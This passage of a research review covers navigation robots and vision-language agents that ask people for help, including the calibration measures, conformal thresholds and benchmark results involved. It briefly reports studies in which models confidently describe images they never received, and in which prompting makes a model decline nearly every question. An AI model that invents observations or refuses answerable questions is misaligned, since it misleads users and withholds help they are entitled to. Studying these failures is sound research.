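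Singh and colleagues also tested the probability-gap rule from Just Ask. With at most 20 expert steps per episode, the rule reached 61% success and the trained network 70%, even though the rule's navigator had trained in more homes. In Just Ask, by contrast, the rule did better than the trained policy in new houses. One likely reason for the difference is the task, in which a navigator can keep searching the same two rooms while being quite sure of each next step. Only its memory of the search shows that it is making no progress.

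Eleven of the researchers' colleagues then took the expert's place in 131 episodes. They saw the robot's view and an overhead plan of the home, and steered with the keyboard. The success rate was 81.6%, compared with 87.7% for the route planner and 55.7% for the navigator alone. Many episodes failed because people ended the search when they could see the object but the robot was still more than a metre away.

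In the same episodes, the agent still succeeded 80.2% of the time when the expert chose 40% of its steps at random, and 61.8% of the time when the expert chose 80% at random, although the network had not been trained with such experts. These errors are fairly harmless because the expert can correct a random step with the next one. But a person who wrongly believes that the keys are upstairs would confidently steer the robot to the wrong floor.

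The navigator does not learn from being steered, so it may ask for help again at the same spot. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect it to frustrate users.

### The price of a question and the habits of a helper

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and their navigators were weak by current standards. Without help, they succeeded in 47%, 3% and 52% of tasks in new surroundings, whereas the GPT-6 Astra navigator that Sheng and colleagues tested followed 86 of 100 routes. Almost any correct hint is useful to a navigator that fails half the time, so the size of the early gains is a poor guide to how much asking would help today. Researchers still use reinforcement learning to train agents to ask, now also with language models, as in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025).

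Setting the penalty for asking a question remains a problem whatever the navigator. In every one of these systems the experimenter chose it, and none based it on measurements of people's time or annoyance. When Chi and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.4 to 0.5, questions in new houses fell from 0.85 to 0.15 per task and success fell by ten points. Ask4Help lets the user adjust the balance between questions and success, but only by setting a penalty for failure, which stays the same for a whole episode even if the user becomes busy. Four years later, Zhao and colleagues still use a fixed penalty for each of four types of question.

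Learning from reward also takes a very large number of attempts. Ask4Help's network trained for 15 million steps, far too many for a person to supervise, so the helper in training has to be a program, and the policy can come to depend on that program's habits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, show how far this can go. Their navigator searches simulated kitchens, and when it asks, a teacher marks the target in its camera image if the target is in view. With familiar kitchens and objects, the results were:

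| Teacher present in training | Success with teacher | Success without teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Never | not tested | 35.2% |
| In 25% of episodes | 51.6% | 40.6% |
| In 75% of episodes | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| Always | 70.9% | 4.8% |

A navigator that had always had a teacher could barely navigate without one, and did far worse than a navigator that had never had one. Over a third of the first navigator's actions were questions, which in this experiment carried only the small penalty that applied to every action.

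Leaving the teacher out of some training episodes largely solved the problem in familiar kitchens, but it lowered success in new kitchens when the teacher was present. There, a navigator trained with a teacher in every episode succeeded in 71.4% of searches, while one trained with a teacher in 75% of episodes succeeded in only 50.1%. When Zhang and colleagues made the teacher's answers less accurate by distorting the outlines it drew, success in familiar kitchens fell from 70.9% to 58.8% for a navigator trained only with exact outlines.

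## Calibration tests: does the agent know when it is about to fail?

An agent that should ask for help only when it is in trouble needs a signal of trouble that is available as it moves. It usually can't tell how far away the goal is or whether its last turn was right, so it has to rely on its own outputs, its camera images and its past actions. Researchers test such signals by comparing them with what happened afterwards, often without letting the agent ask for help.

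A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct outcomes:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of cases. To decide when to ask, a navigator also needs to be less confident when it is about to fail. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 if confidence is random and 1 if every success had higher confidence than every failure.

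A navigator that succeeds in 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help it choose when to ask. Another navigator might report 99% before every success and 95% before every failure. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% would separate all its failures from its successes.

### Four signals and how they mislead

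A navigator's network gives each possible action a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. Their entropy, computed as for the two doors, is high when no action stands out. The highest probability, or the gap between the top two that Just Ask used, measures much the same thing. All of these take almost no computation, but they only measure how strongly the network prefers one action. A navigator that mistakes a mirror for a doorway may give "forward" a probability of 0.97. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, such as when two routes around a table are equally good.

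A designer can also estimate confidence by running a model several times with some random variation and counting the answers, though this takes more computation. If 12 of 20 runs choose the left door, the estimated confidence in that door is 0.6. Comparing separately trained models works the same way. Agreement is reassuring only if the errors are independent, and models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, ran a language model 20 times with different examples in its prompt. In some situations it never chose the correct option, which therefore got an estimated probability of zero.

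Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so designers ask them to state their confidence. That statement is itself generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports on a Stanford study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described visual details when they had received no image.

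A separate predictor can learn from past routes whose outcomes are known. Let $x$ be a description of a route so far, such as the navigator's internal state and recent turns, and let $z$ be 1 if the route ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the predicted probability of failure $\hat p(x)$ to reduce

$$-z\log \hat p(x)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\hat p(x)\big)$$

Such a predictor can catch confident errors because its labels come from outcomes, not the navigator's own preferences. It goes wrong when it learns a coincidental pattern in the training routes. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns that failure often coincides with reaching a benchmark's step limit. A predictor that learns to treat long routes as failures will miss the failure of a navigator that stops early in the wrong room.

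### Confidence in words: a test in Minecraft

In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) had agents playing the video game Minecraft state how confident they were in what they perceived and in what they planned. The researchers compared these statements with the game's internal data and with task success. The 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. The agents ran on GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, or on one of two models adapted to the game, MineLLM and STEVE.

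| What the agent does to state its confidence | GPT-4V: ECE / AUROC | MineLLM: ECE / AUROC | STEVE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a direct question | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Reviews its answer in a new session | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Reasons step by step first | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| Writes a plan first | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
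| Lists several answers with probabilities | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

When asked directly for its confidence, MineLLM separated successes from failures barely better than chance. Reasoning step by step helped all three models, and GPT-4V with this prompt separated them best of any combination of model and prompt. When GPT-4V listed several answers instead, it was almost as well calibrated but much worse at telling successes from failures. Confidence in perception predicted failure better than confidence in reasoning (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.71). A long plan can go wrong at any step, and errors accumulate.

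Yu and colleagues also had the agent generate several possible actions before stating its confidence. Repeating this 15 times reduced ECE from 0.18 to 0.14. That gain may be noise, because the reported errors for this method and two others they tested the same way were 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23 at zero repetitions, when no method is yet in use and the errors should be identical.

### KnowNo: a threshold from past cases

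Someone has to decide how low a robot's confidence must be before it asks for help, whatever signal the robot uses. KnowNo, built by Ren and colleagues, sets this threshold by conformal prediction. Its robots handle objects on tables and kitchen counters rather than search buildings, but they face the same choice between acting and asking.

Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability to each letter rather than to each whole sentence, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

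To calibrate the system, a person marks the correct option in $N$ past situations. Each situation gets the score

$$s_i = 1-p_i(\text{correct option})$$

which is high if the model gave the correct option little probability. If the user allows an error rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score with rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, the rank is $100\times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the plastic bowl has 0.60 and the metal one 0.30, both survive and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl has 0.92, only that option survives and the robot acts.

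The 90th smallest score is the right cutoff because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. At 90 of those 100 ranks, the new score is no higher than the cutoff, so the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With an overconfident model, the robot still meets the target, but it keeps more options and asks for help more often. The method needs enough old cases, however. With only eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

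### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the rate for any one set is typically about three percentage points higher or lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, chosen so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

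Conformal prediction's guarantee is also an average over situations. It limits how often a robot is confidently wrong overall, but doesn't identify the cases in which this happens. If a tenth of the cases occur in dark rooms, a robot could be wrong in every dark room, right everywhere else, and still meet a 90% target. In the dark, a single wrong option might remain each time, so the robot would never ask for help there.

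The rank argument also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. It fails if a company calibrates a robot in an office and then sends it to a hospital, and the method gives no warning. Even within one task, each action changes the situations that follow. KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. The robot then uses the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

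For the task to succeed, the helper must also choose correctly, the text must describe everything relevant in the scene, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. Ren and colleagues name all three as limits of their guarantee.

### KnowNo against simpler rules

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with other methods in simulation, where a robot arm moved bowls and blocks after ambiguous instructions, such as to put a block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. The target was 85% success. They ran 200 trials per method in each of three settings, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall.

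KnowNo's main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities without calibrating them, adding options from most to least probable until their sum reaches the target. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Counting the model's answers over 20 runs also worked well at lower success levels, but success eventually stopped rising because in some cases no run had chosen the correct option. Prompting the model to state whether it was certain was efficient at some success levels, but users could not choose the level. Prompting it to list all the plausible options worked worst.

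Ren and colleagues then tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen. The team tuned Simple Set to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo in simulation, so that the amount of help would be comparable.

| Test and target | Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
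| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help on a share of decisions that was 14 percentage points lower in both tests. It still asked at least once in 92% of its 50 sorting trials. In the kitchen, its plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it could not always carry out a correct plan. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, also met the target for plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the stronger model.

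### GroundControl: failure in the shape of a route

Action probabilities may not reveal that a navigator is going in circles, as Ask4Help's searches suggested, so GroundControl scores the whole route. It follows the distance to the goal with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next measurement from the current value and its rate of change. If the navigator has been getting 0.25 metres closer at each step and suddenly moves away, the measured distance differs from the prediction. The filter expresses the surprise as

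$$\frac{\nu_t^2}{S_t}$$

where $\nu_t$ is the difference at step $t$ and $S_t$ is the variance the filter expected. The final score combines the navigator's most suspicious step with four features of the route: how much of the original distance it covered, how often it got closer, how direct its approach was, and how often it reversed its previous action.

Darabi and colleagues applied the score to 300 episodes. They sorted the episodes from least to most suspicious and calculated the failure rate among the least suspicious 10%, 20% and so on. The figures below are averages of this rate over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better:

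| Signal | GPT-4o as navigator | GPT-5-mini as navigator |
|---|---|---|
| GroundControl | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| How evenly the navigator used its actions | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Changes between successive plans | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Share of actions the simulator rejected | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Random order | 0.48 | 0.35 |

GroundControl's ranking was almost perfect because its score uses the true distance to the goal, including the distance at the end of the episode. An episode counts as a success if the navigator gets within 1 metre of the target, so the score already includes most of the information that determines success. A robot looking for an object in an unfamiliar home doesn't have this measurement.

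The comparison also doesn't test entropy fairly. The baseline that Darabi and colleagues call predictive entropy measures how evenly a navigator used its eight actions during an episode, not how uncertain it was about each action. Their conformal baseline, which did worse than random order, extrapolates the distance to the goal and has little in common with KnowNo's choice between options.

A navigator can count its own reversals without knowing where the goal is, so a real robot could use signs like this to detect likely failure. VNLA's rule of asking for help after nine steps at the same viewpoint uses the same kind of sign. Darabi and colleagues don't report how well reversals alone predict failure. They computed all scores after the episodes ended, and they describe but do not test a controller that would switch to a recovery routine or halt when the running score gets too high.

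### Questions that have no answer yet

Sometimes an agent should decline to answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study this in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, which covers embodied question answering, where an agent answers questions about a building from what it has seen there. They first showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions from them. By their count, 32.4% of the questions lacked information the agent would need. Annotators then wrote 1,636 questions that an agent should decline to answer, and the benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs them with 1,636 answerable ones.

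The table shows how often people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, declined when they should have:

| Reason to decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Information is missing | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The agent would have to touch something | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
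| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is none.) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Asking the user would help most with questions like the one about the white cabinets, since she knows which one she means. No model declined to answer more than 11% of these questions. Most models did far better on questions like the one about the vase, where asking the user would presumably help less, since she is unlikely to know who put it there if she is asking.

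Wu and colleagues then added prompts that encouraged models to decline. One model with 7 billion parameters declined 75.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its accuracy in deciding whether to answer stayed at about 60%. With the more detailed prompt, an agent that explored the building declined 99.5% of unanswerable questions, but only because it declined nearly all questions. The prompts made the models decline more often without making them better at recognising which questions they could answer. Reasoning at length before answering did not help either. In the largest version of Qwen3-VL they tested, it reduced justified refusals from 31.3% to 21.7%.

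Training on examples raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 26.9% to 83.3%, but the models had only learned which wordings usually lack an answer. The result was the same when Wu and colleagues supplied random images, and a simple classifier that used only the words of the question reached 85.1%. Wording doesn't help with the white cabinet, because only the images show how many white cabinets there are.

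Ambiguous questions also disrupted navigation. Wu and colleagues rewrote questions to make them unanswerable while keeping the same target object. The agent then reached the target in 61.4% of episodes, down from 77.2%, and processed 51 images, up from 36. Among 100 successful episodes, the path became longer in 44 and shorter in 40, so route length is a poor sign of an unclear instruction.

### Asking for a better view

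A model may recognise that it lacks information but still not know what to ask for. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on images that don't show enough to answer the question. In one task, toy blocks hide an object. The model can name the object, decline to answer, or suggest moving the blocks, in which case it gets a new image. Other tasks use blurred photographs, unfinished sketches or unhelpful camera angles. The benchmark excludes cases that models could often guess from the first image.

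The models identified 79.8% of the objects when given a clear image, but about 17.5% when they had to request a better image first. For objects behind blocks, the same requirement lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 8.2%. Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3 scored 27.1% with 1 billion parameters and 12.7% with 8 billion.

Some models made many more requests than others, so De Min and colleagues checked whether these requests made sense. They replaced the useful options with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. Of the six models they examined closely, the three that had rarely made requests now made 60% to 90% fewer. The three that had made the most requests kept choosing them. LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, for example, chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37% when the options were useful. These models apparently just tended not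 to decline, so a high rate of requests is weak evidence that a model can identify what information it lacks.

Hints such as "moving the occluding object might reveal what is behind it" raised average accuracy to 25.8%, no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases with hints, models kept making requests until they reached the limit and never identified the object.

Training by reward was more successful. A correct answer earned 1, a valid request earned a fixed amount $r$, and anything else earned nothing. A model that would be right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average by answering, so it should make a request whenever

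$$p<r$$

Training with this reward thus gives the model a confidence threshold. With $r=0.75$, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 11.0% to 38.6% and made 1.2 requests per task. It also improved on types of task it was not trained on. With $r=1$, answering never earns more than a request, and the same model made 15.1 requests per task. The other model tested did better at that setting, reaching 40.7% with 3.7 requests per task. In each setting, all valid requests earned the same reward, whether or not the next image would have shown enough to answer.

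AbstainEQA and ProactiveBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. The checks with random images and irrelevant requests are useful for testing any later model.

### Signals in unfamiliar environments

Danesh and colleagues compared several of these signals in YRC-Bench, their benchmark for handing control to an expert. They used the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and two measures based on the raw scores. They also tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar situations close to a single point and treats anything that lands far from it as unfamiliar.

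Danesh and colleagues set each signal's threshold using the weaker copy of the agent that they had trained for simulated tests. They tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the signal's values and kept the one that worked best.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Handing over at random moments, with only the frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals from the agent's action scores did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 environments. An unfamiliar situation can still be easy, since a maze with new colours may have the same solution as before.

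Choosing better cut-offs would not have helped much. When Danesh and colleagues selected them using the real test conditions, results barely improved in most environments. Replacing the simple rules with a neural network trained with the expert on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, such networks did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop useful, easily extracted information about its uncertainty. The experts were programs, so the results don't cover a human expert who is sometimes busy or wrong.

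### Would help have helped?

Several signals predict error to some extent. Stated confidence did so in Minecraft when a strong model reasoned step by step first, and action probabilities do so in some environments. None has proved reliable in surroundings unlike the training data, where a robot most needs a warning. But a robot that could predict its failures perfectly would still not know when to ask. For a situation $s$, the benefit of help is

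$$\Delta(s)=P(\text{success}\mid s,\text{help})-P(\text{success}\mid s,\text{alone})$$

A failure signal estimates only the agent's chance of succeeding alone, not its chance of succeeding with help. Help can't raise the chance of success above 100%, so the chance of failing alone is the most that help can add, and the actual benefit may be far smaller. Suppose two robots each have a 60% chance of failing alone. One is at a junction and can follow directions, so an answer might raise its chance of success from 40% to 95%. The other can't tell a door from a cupboard, so the same answer adds nothing. HANNA's navigator often misread directions in new houses, which made it closer to the second robot.

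KnowNo's sets of options come closer to predicting the benefit of help. If the plastic bowl and the metal bowl both remain in the set, someone who knows the right one can settle the choice. But the set doesn't indicate whether the person knows, or whether the robot can then carry out the step. The networks trained with the expert in YRC-Bench could learn to predict the benefit directly because their reward depended on what happened after each handover, but this required the expert and the test tasks during training.

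A more direct test would pick moments when a navigator is equally unsure, give help at a random half of them, and compare the outcomes. None of these studies reports this comparison.

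## Simulation experiments: language-model navigators that question the user

Most of the trained navigators described so far had little choice in what to ask. VNLA's navigator could only signal for help, and HARI's picked one of three fixed requests. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly handled the dialogue with general language models, which can ask about almost anything without training on recorded dialogues. This makes testing harder because researchers can't prepare answers in advance, so a second model usually plays the user.

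Many of these navigators ask what the user wants as well as which way to go. Because navigators are quickly getting better at finding their way, questions about what the user wants may remain useful for longer than questions about the route.

### Finding Alice's computer

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Think, Act, and Ask*, introduced ZIPON, a task in which a robot has to find a particular person's belongings, such as Alice's computer in a room with three computers. GPT-4 controls the robot by choosing from a list of functions, such as searching the room, looking at an object up close, or talking to the user. If the user confirms that a desk is Alice's, the robot stores "Alice's desk" at that place on its map. It also stores denials so that it can avoid proposing the same object again.

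Dai and colleagues tested the robot with simulated users who gave only one kind of reply at a time:

| What the user provides | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2% |
| Yes or no | 54.2% |
| The name of the object the robot has actually reached | 59.0% |
| A description of the target | 63.7% |
| Landmarks near the target | 69.5% |
| A rough route to the target | 80.3% |

A plain yes or no from the user almost doubled the success rate, but part of this gain comes from extra attempts. A robot that hears "no" can try another computer, while the robot without a user apparently had only one try. Routes helped most, even though the task is about whose computer it is, because the robot also has to reach the computer.

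### AIUTA: questioning itself before the user

Taioli and colleagues built AIUTA, the navigator in the "Find the picture" episode, by combining existing models without further training. It does most of its work before it asks the user anything.

The vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters, describes each detected picture, but it may leave out important details, such as what the picture shows. GPT-4o, which does the text-based reasoning, therefore writes further questions, and the vision-language model answers them from the same image.

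The next step is to remove details that may be wrong. GPT-4o turns each detail into a question, such as whether the wall is light blue, and the vision-language model must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Since only three answers are possible, the program can compare their probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ directly. It computes their entropy and divides it by the highest possible value, so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

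$$u=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i}{\log 3}$$

AIUTA treats an answer as uncertain if $u$ is above 0.75. If the probabilities for a question about the black frame are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, $u$ is 0.36 and AIUTA keeps the frame in the description. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the light-blue wall, $u$ is 0.94 and AIUTA removes the wall. The threshold is lenient, since probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 still count as certain. AIUTA uses a similar question to check whether the image contains a picture, and if the answer is "no" or uncertain, the navigator walks on.

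This check only catches mistakes that the vision-language model is unsure about. If the model confidently describes a dark brown frame as black, the error stays in the description, and the navigator may pass the right picture without asking.

GPT-4o then scores how well the cleaned description matches the known facts and, at the same time, writes a possible question for the user. The question must be about the target, not the camera image. The navigator asks it only if the score is at least 5 but below 7. After each answer, GPT-4o scores the same candidate again, for up to four rounds.

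Suppose the user has already said that the picture shows a harbour, as in the earlier example. The navigator passes a flower painting without asking anything. The next picture shows boats on open water and scores 6, so the navigator asks about the frame. The user says the frame is white, and since this one is black, the navigator keeps searching. The last picture shows a harbour and has a white frame, so the navigator stops.

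AIUTA took about 26 seconds to process each candidate on one graphics card, though Taioli and colleagues had not tried to make it fast.

### What CoIN-Bench measures

Taioli and colleagues tested AIUTA on their own benchmark, CoIN-Bench, which divides its 1,649 episodes by whether the trained navigators had seen the target's category in training, seen it under another name, or never seen it. AIUTA is built on the exploration method VLFM.

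| Navigator | Information at the start | Seen | Seen under another name | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic (trained) | Full description | 6.6% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| PSL (trained) | Full description | 8.8% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| OVON (trained) | Category | 8.2% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| VLFM (no training) | Category | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIUTA (no training) | Category, may ask | 7.4% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

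AIUTA did best on new categories. It asked between 1.13 and 1.67 questions per successful episode, depending on the group. Taioli and colleagues report a roughly sevenfold to fourteenfold improvement over VLFM, but VLFM had no successes in two of the three groups, so the ratio is undefined for those two.

Taioli and colleagues attribute VLFM's failures to the distractors. But VLFM stopped at a distractor in only 0.8% to 4.6% of episodes, so it usually failed to stop properly at any object of the right category. AIUTA's advantage must therefore come partly from other changes, such as checking each detection and continuing the search after a poor match. They did not test AIUTA with a user who never answers, so the results don't show how much the answers contributed.

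Given the average numbers of distractors, a navigator that could find every candidate and picked one at random would succeed in at least 18%, 14% and 16% of episodes in the three groups. AIUTA reached this level only in the second group. Its main problem was finding and recognising objects. This is consistent with its much higher success rate in the trial with 20 people, for which Taioli and colleagues had chosen episodes with a detectable target.

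They also removed two parts of AIUTA, the self-questioning and the option to pass a poor match without asking:

| Self-questioning | May pass without asking | Success | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.2% | 3.57 |
| No | Yes | 8.6% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 9.9% | 4.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.5% | 1.68 |

Neither part raised success much by itself, which makes sense because passing a candidate without asking the user is safe only if the description is accurate. But the percentages fit a test of 152 episodes, which would mean 22 successes for the full system and 13 to 15 for the others, a difference that chance could produce. The drop in questions is larger, but it is also based on few successful episodes.

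To test the entropy check separately, Taioli and colleagues collected 502 questions about 102 images and had three people answer each question. A model gains up to one point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The entropy check scored 21.1 out of 100, compared with 15.9 for always taking the most probable answer. An existing method for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored 20.5, so the gain comes more from declining some questions than from the particular formula. Later work examines the questions to the user more closely, including the benchmark QAsk-Nav, which was used to re-test AIUTA, and the navigator TANDEM.

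### VL-LN Bench: a user who also knows the way

AIUTA's simulated user has only an image of the target. In the benchmark that Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-LN Bench*, describe, the oracle also knows the building. The navigator starts with an instruction such as "Search for the chair" and can ask for three kinds of information:

| Kind of question | Example | How the oracle answers |
|---|---|---|
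| Attribute | What colour is it? | GPT-4o answers from stored data about the target |
| Route | Where should I go? | Rules put the next 4 metres of the shortest path into words |
| Confirmation | Is this the right computer? | Yes, if the target is centred in the view and within 3 metres |

For answers about the route, the rules identify sharp turns and changes of room and link each to the nearest striking object, as in "when you reach the brown table, turn right".

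The benchmark also supplies more training data than any set of human recordings, with 41,891 routes and 95,559 questions and answers. A program generated them by exploring 90 scanned buildings. The program asks about an attribute at the start and asks for confirmation whenever it sees an object of the target's category. It usually explores the nearest unexplored area, but one time in ten it heads for the area closest to the target, and then it asks for the route. A model can learn from this that good directions follow a route question, but it can't learn to ask when it is lost, because the program's route questions don't depend on whether the program is lost.

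Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, one with the dialogues and one without, and tested both on 500 episodes. In half of the tests, the navigator received a full description of the target instead of just its category.

| Navigator | Category only | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without dialogue | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Trained with dialogue, gets no answers | 15.4% | 21.8% |
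| Trained with dialogue, oracle answers | 20.2% | 25.0% |

When the navigator knew only the target's category, asking questions raised success by about 5 points, nearly as much as giving it a full description did. When it already had a full description, asking added another 3 points, presumably because the answers provided directions and confirmations.

The smaller of these gains is probably due to chance. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from four questions to five, success rose from 18.2% to 20.2%, or by ten of the 500 episodes. But the average number of questions per episode rose only from 1.74 to 1.76, or about ten more questions in total. To explain the gain, almost every extra question would have had to turn a failure into a success.

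The failures show where answers helped. These are the numbers of failed episodes when the navigator started with the category only:

| Reason for failure | Trained without dialogue | Trained with dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Never got near the target | 89 | 71 |
| Got near it but did not recognise it | 151 | 146 |
| Stopped at a distractor | 159 | 145 |
| Stopped slightly too far away | 30 | 37 |

With a full description, the dialogue helped the navigator follow directions to the right area more often, cutting the first kind of failure from 84 to 46, but failures to recognise a nearby target rose from 127 to 150. In both settings, 73% of the remaining failures involved not recognising the target or stopping at a distractor. This navigator often can't use details about a target's appearance, such as a chair being grey with a black backrest.

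Huang and colleagues then put people in both roles, with 100 episodes for each pairing:

| Navigator | Helper | Success | Exchanges per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 93% | 2.04 |
| Person | Oracle | 91% | 9.72 |
| Trained model | Person | 16% | 1.54 |
| Trained model | Oracle | 17% | 1.66 |

Two exchanges were enough for most pairs of people, so the task doesn't require long conversations. The trained model asked almost as many questions and still failed in five of six episodes. It did no better or worse when a person replaced the oracle, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the oracle is reliable enough for testing. But such a weak navigator is a poor test of a helper. Human navigators needed almost five times as many exchanges with the oracle as with a person, partly because the oracle couldn't answer some of their questions. They also asked it to confirm things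 more often.

### Rewarding useful questions

The trained model in VL-LN Bench asks one or two questions per episode, like the program it imitates. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* trains its model with reward instead of imitation. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot must fetch a particular object. A user might say "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" when the home contains two red cups, a white one and two green ones. The robot must explore to find out which cups there are, and can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's kind or colour, size and location.

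The navigator is a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t=10\,S_t+2.5\,G_t+q_t-0.05\,E_t-0.01$$

Here $S_t$ is 1 when the robot completes the task, $G_t$ is 1 when it reaches an intermediate goal such as picking up the right cup, and $E_t$ is 1 when it asks more questions than its budget allows. The term $q_t$ is the reward for a useful question, and these rewards add up to 1 over a task. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could identify the object.

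The language model Llama 3 determines which questions are useful. From a text listing every object and its location, it generates all good sequences of questions for the task. If four cups of different colours stand on one table, asking about a colour is useful, but asking whether the cup is on the table is not. Llama 3 does this before training starts, because running it during 50 million training steps would take too long. For the same reason, the robot can't word its questions freely.

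Success rates in new homes were as follows. The harder tasks required the robot to tell more objects apart than in training.

| Navigator | Familiar kinds of task | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o with a text description of what it has explored, and examples | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| Small model trained on about 40,000 examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Small model trained by reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |
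| GPT-4o with a text description of the whole home, and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% |

The trained model beat the best competitor with a partial view by 28 and 16 points. The abstract gives margins that don't match these results. GPT-4o did better only when given a complete and correct list of the home's contents. It could evidently work out what to ask, but was much worse at gathering the facts it needed to base its questions on.

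The reward for useful questions was essential. Without it, a model still rewarded for reaching intermediate goals asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary and succeeded in only 34.9% of familiar tasks. A model rewarded only for final success never succeeded.

Even when trained with the full reward, the agent asked about 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. Each question beyond the budget lowers the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the extra step, while success adds 10. An extra question therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The model trained on examples asked too few questions on harder tasks, only 0.8 times the necessary number, so it followed the pattern in its examples even when the task required more questions.

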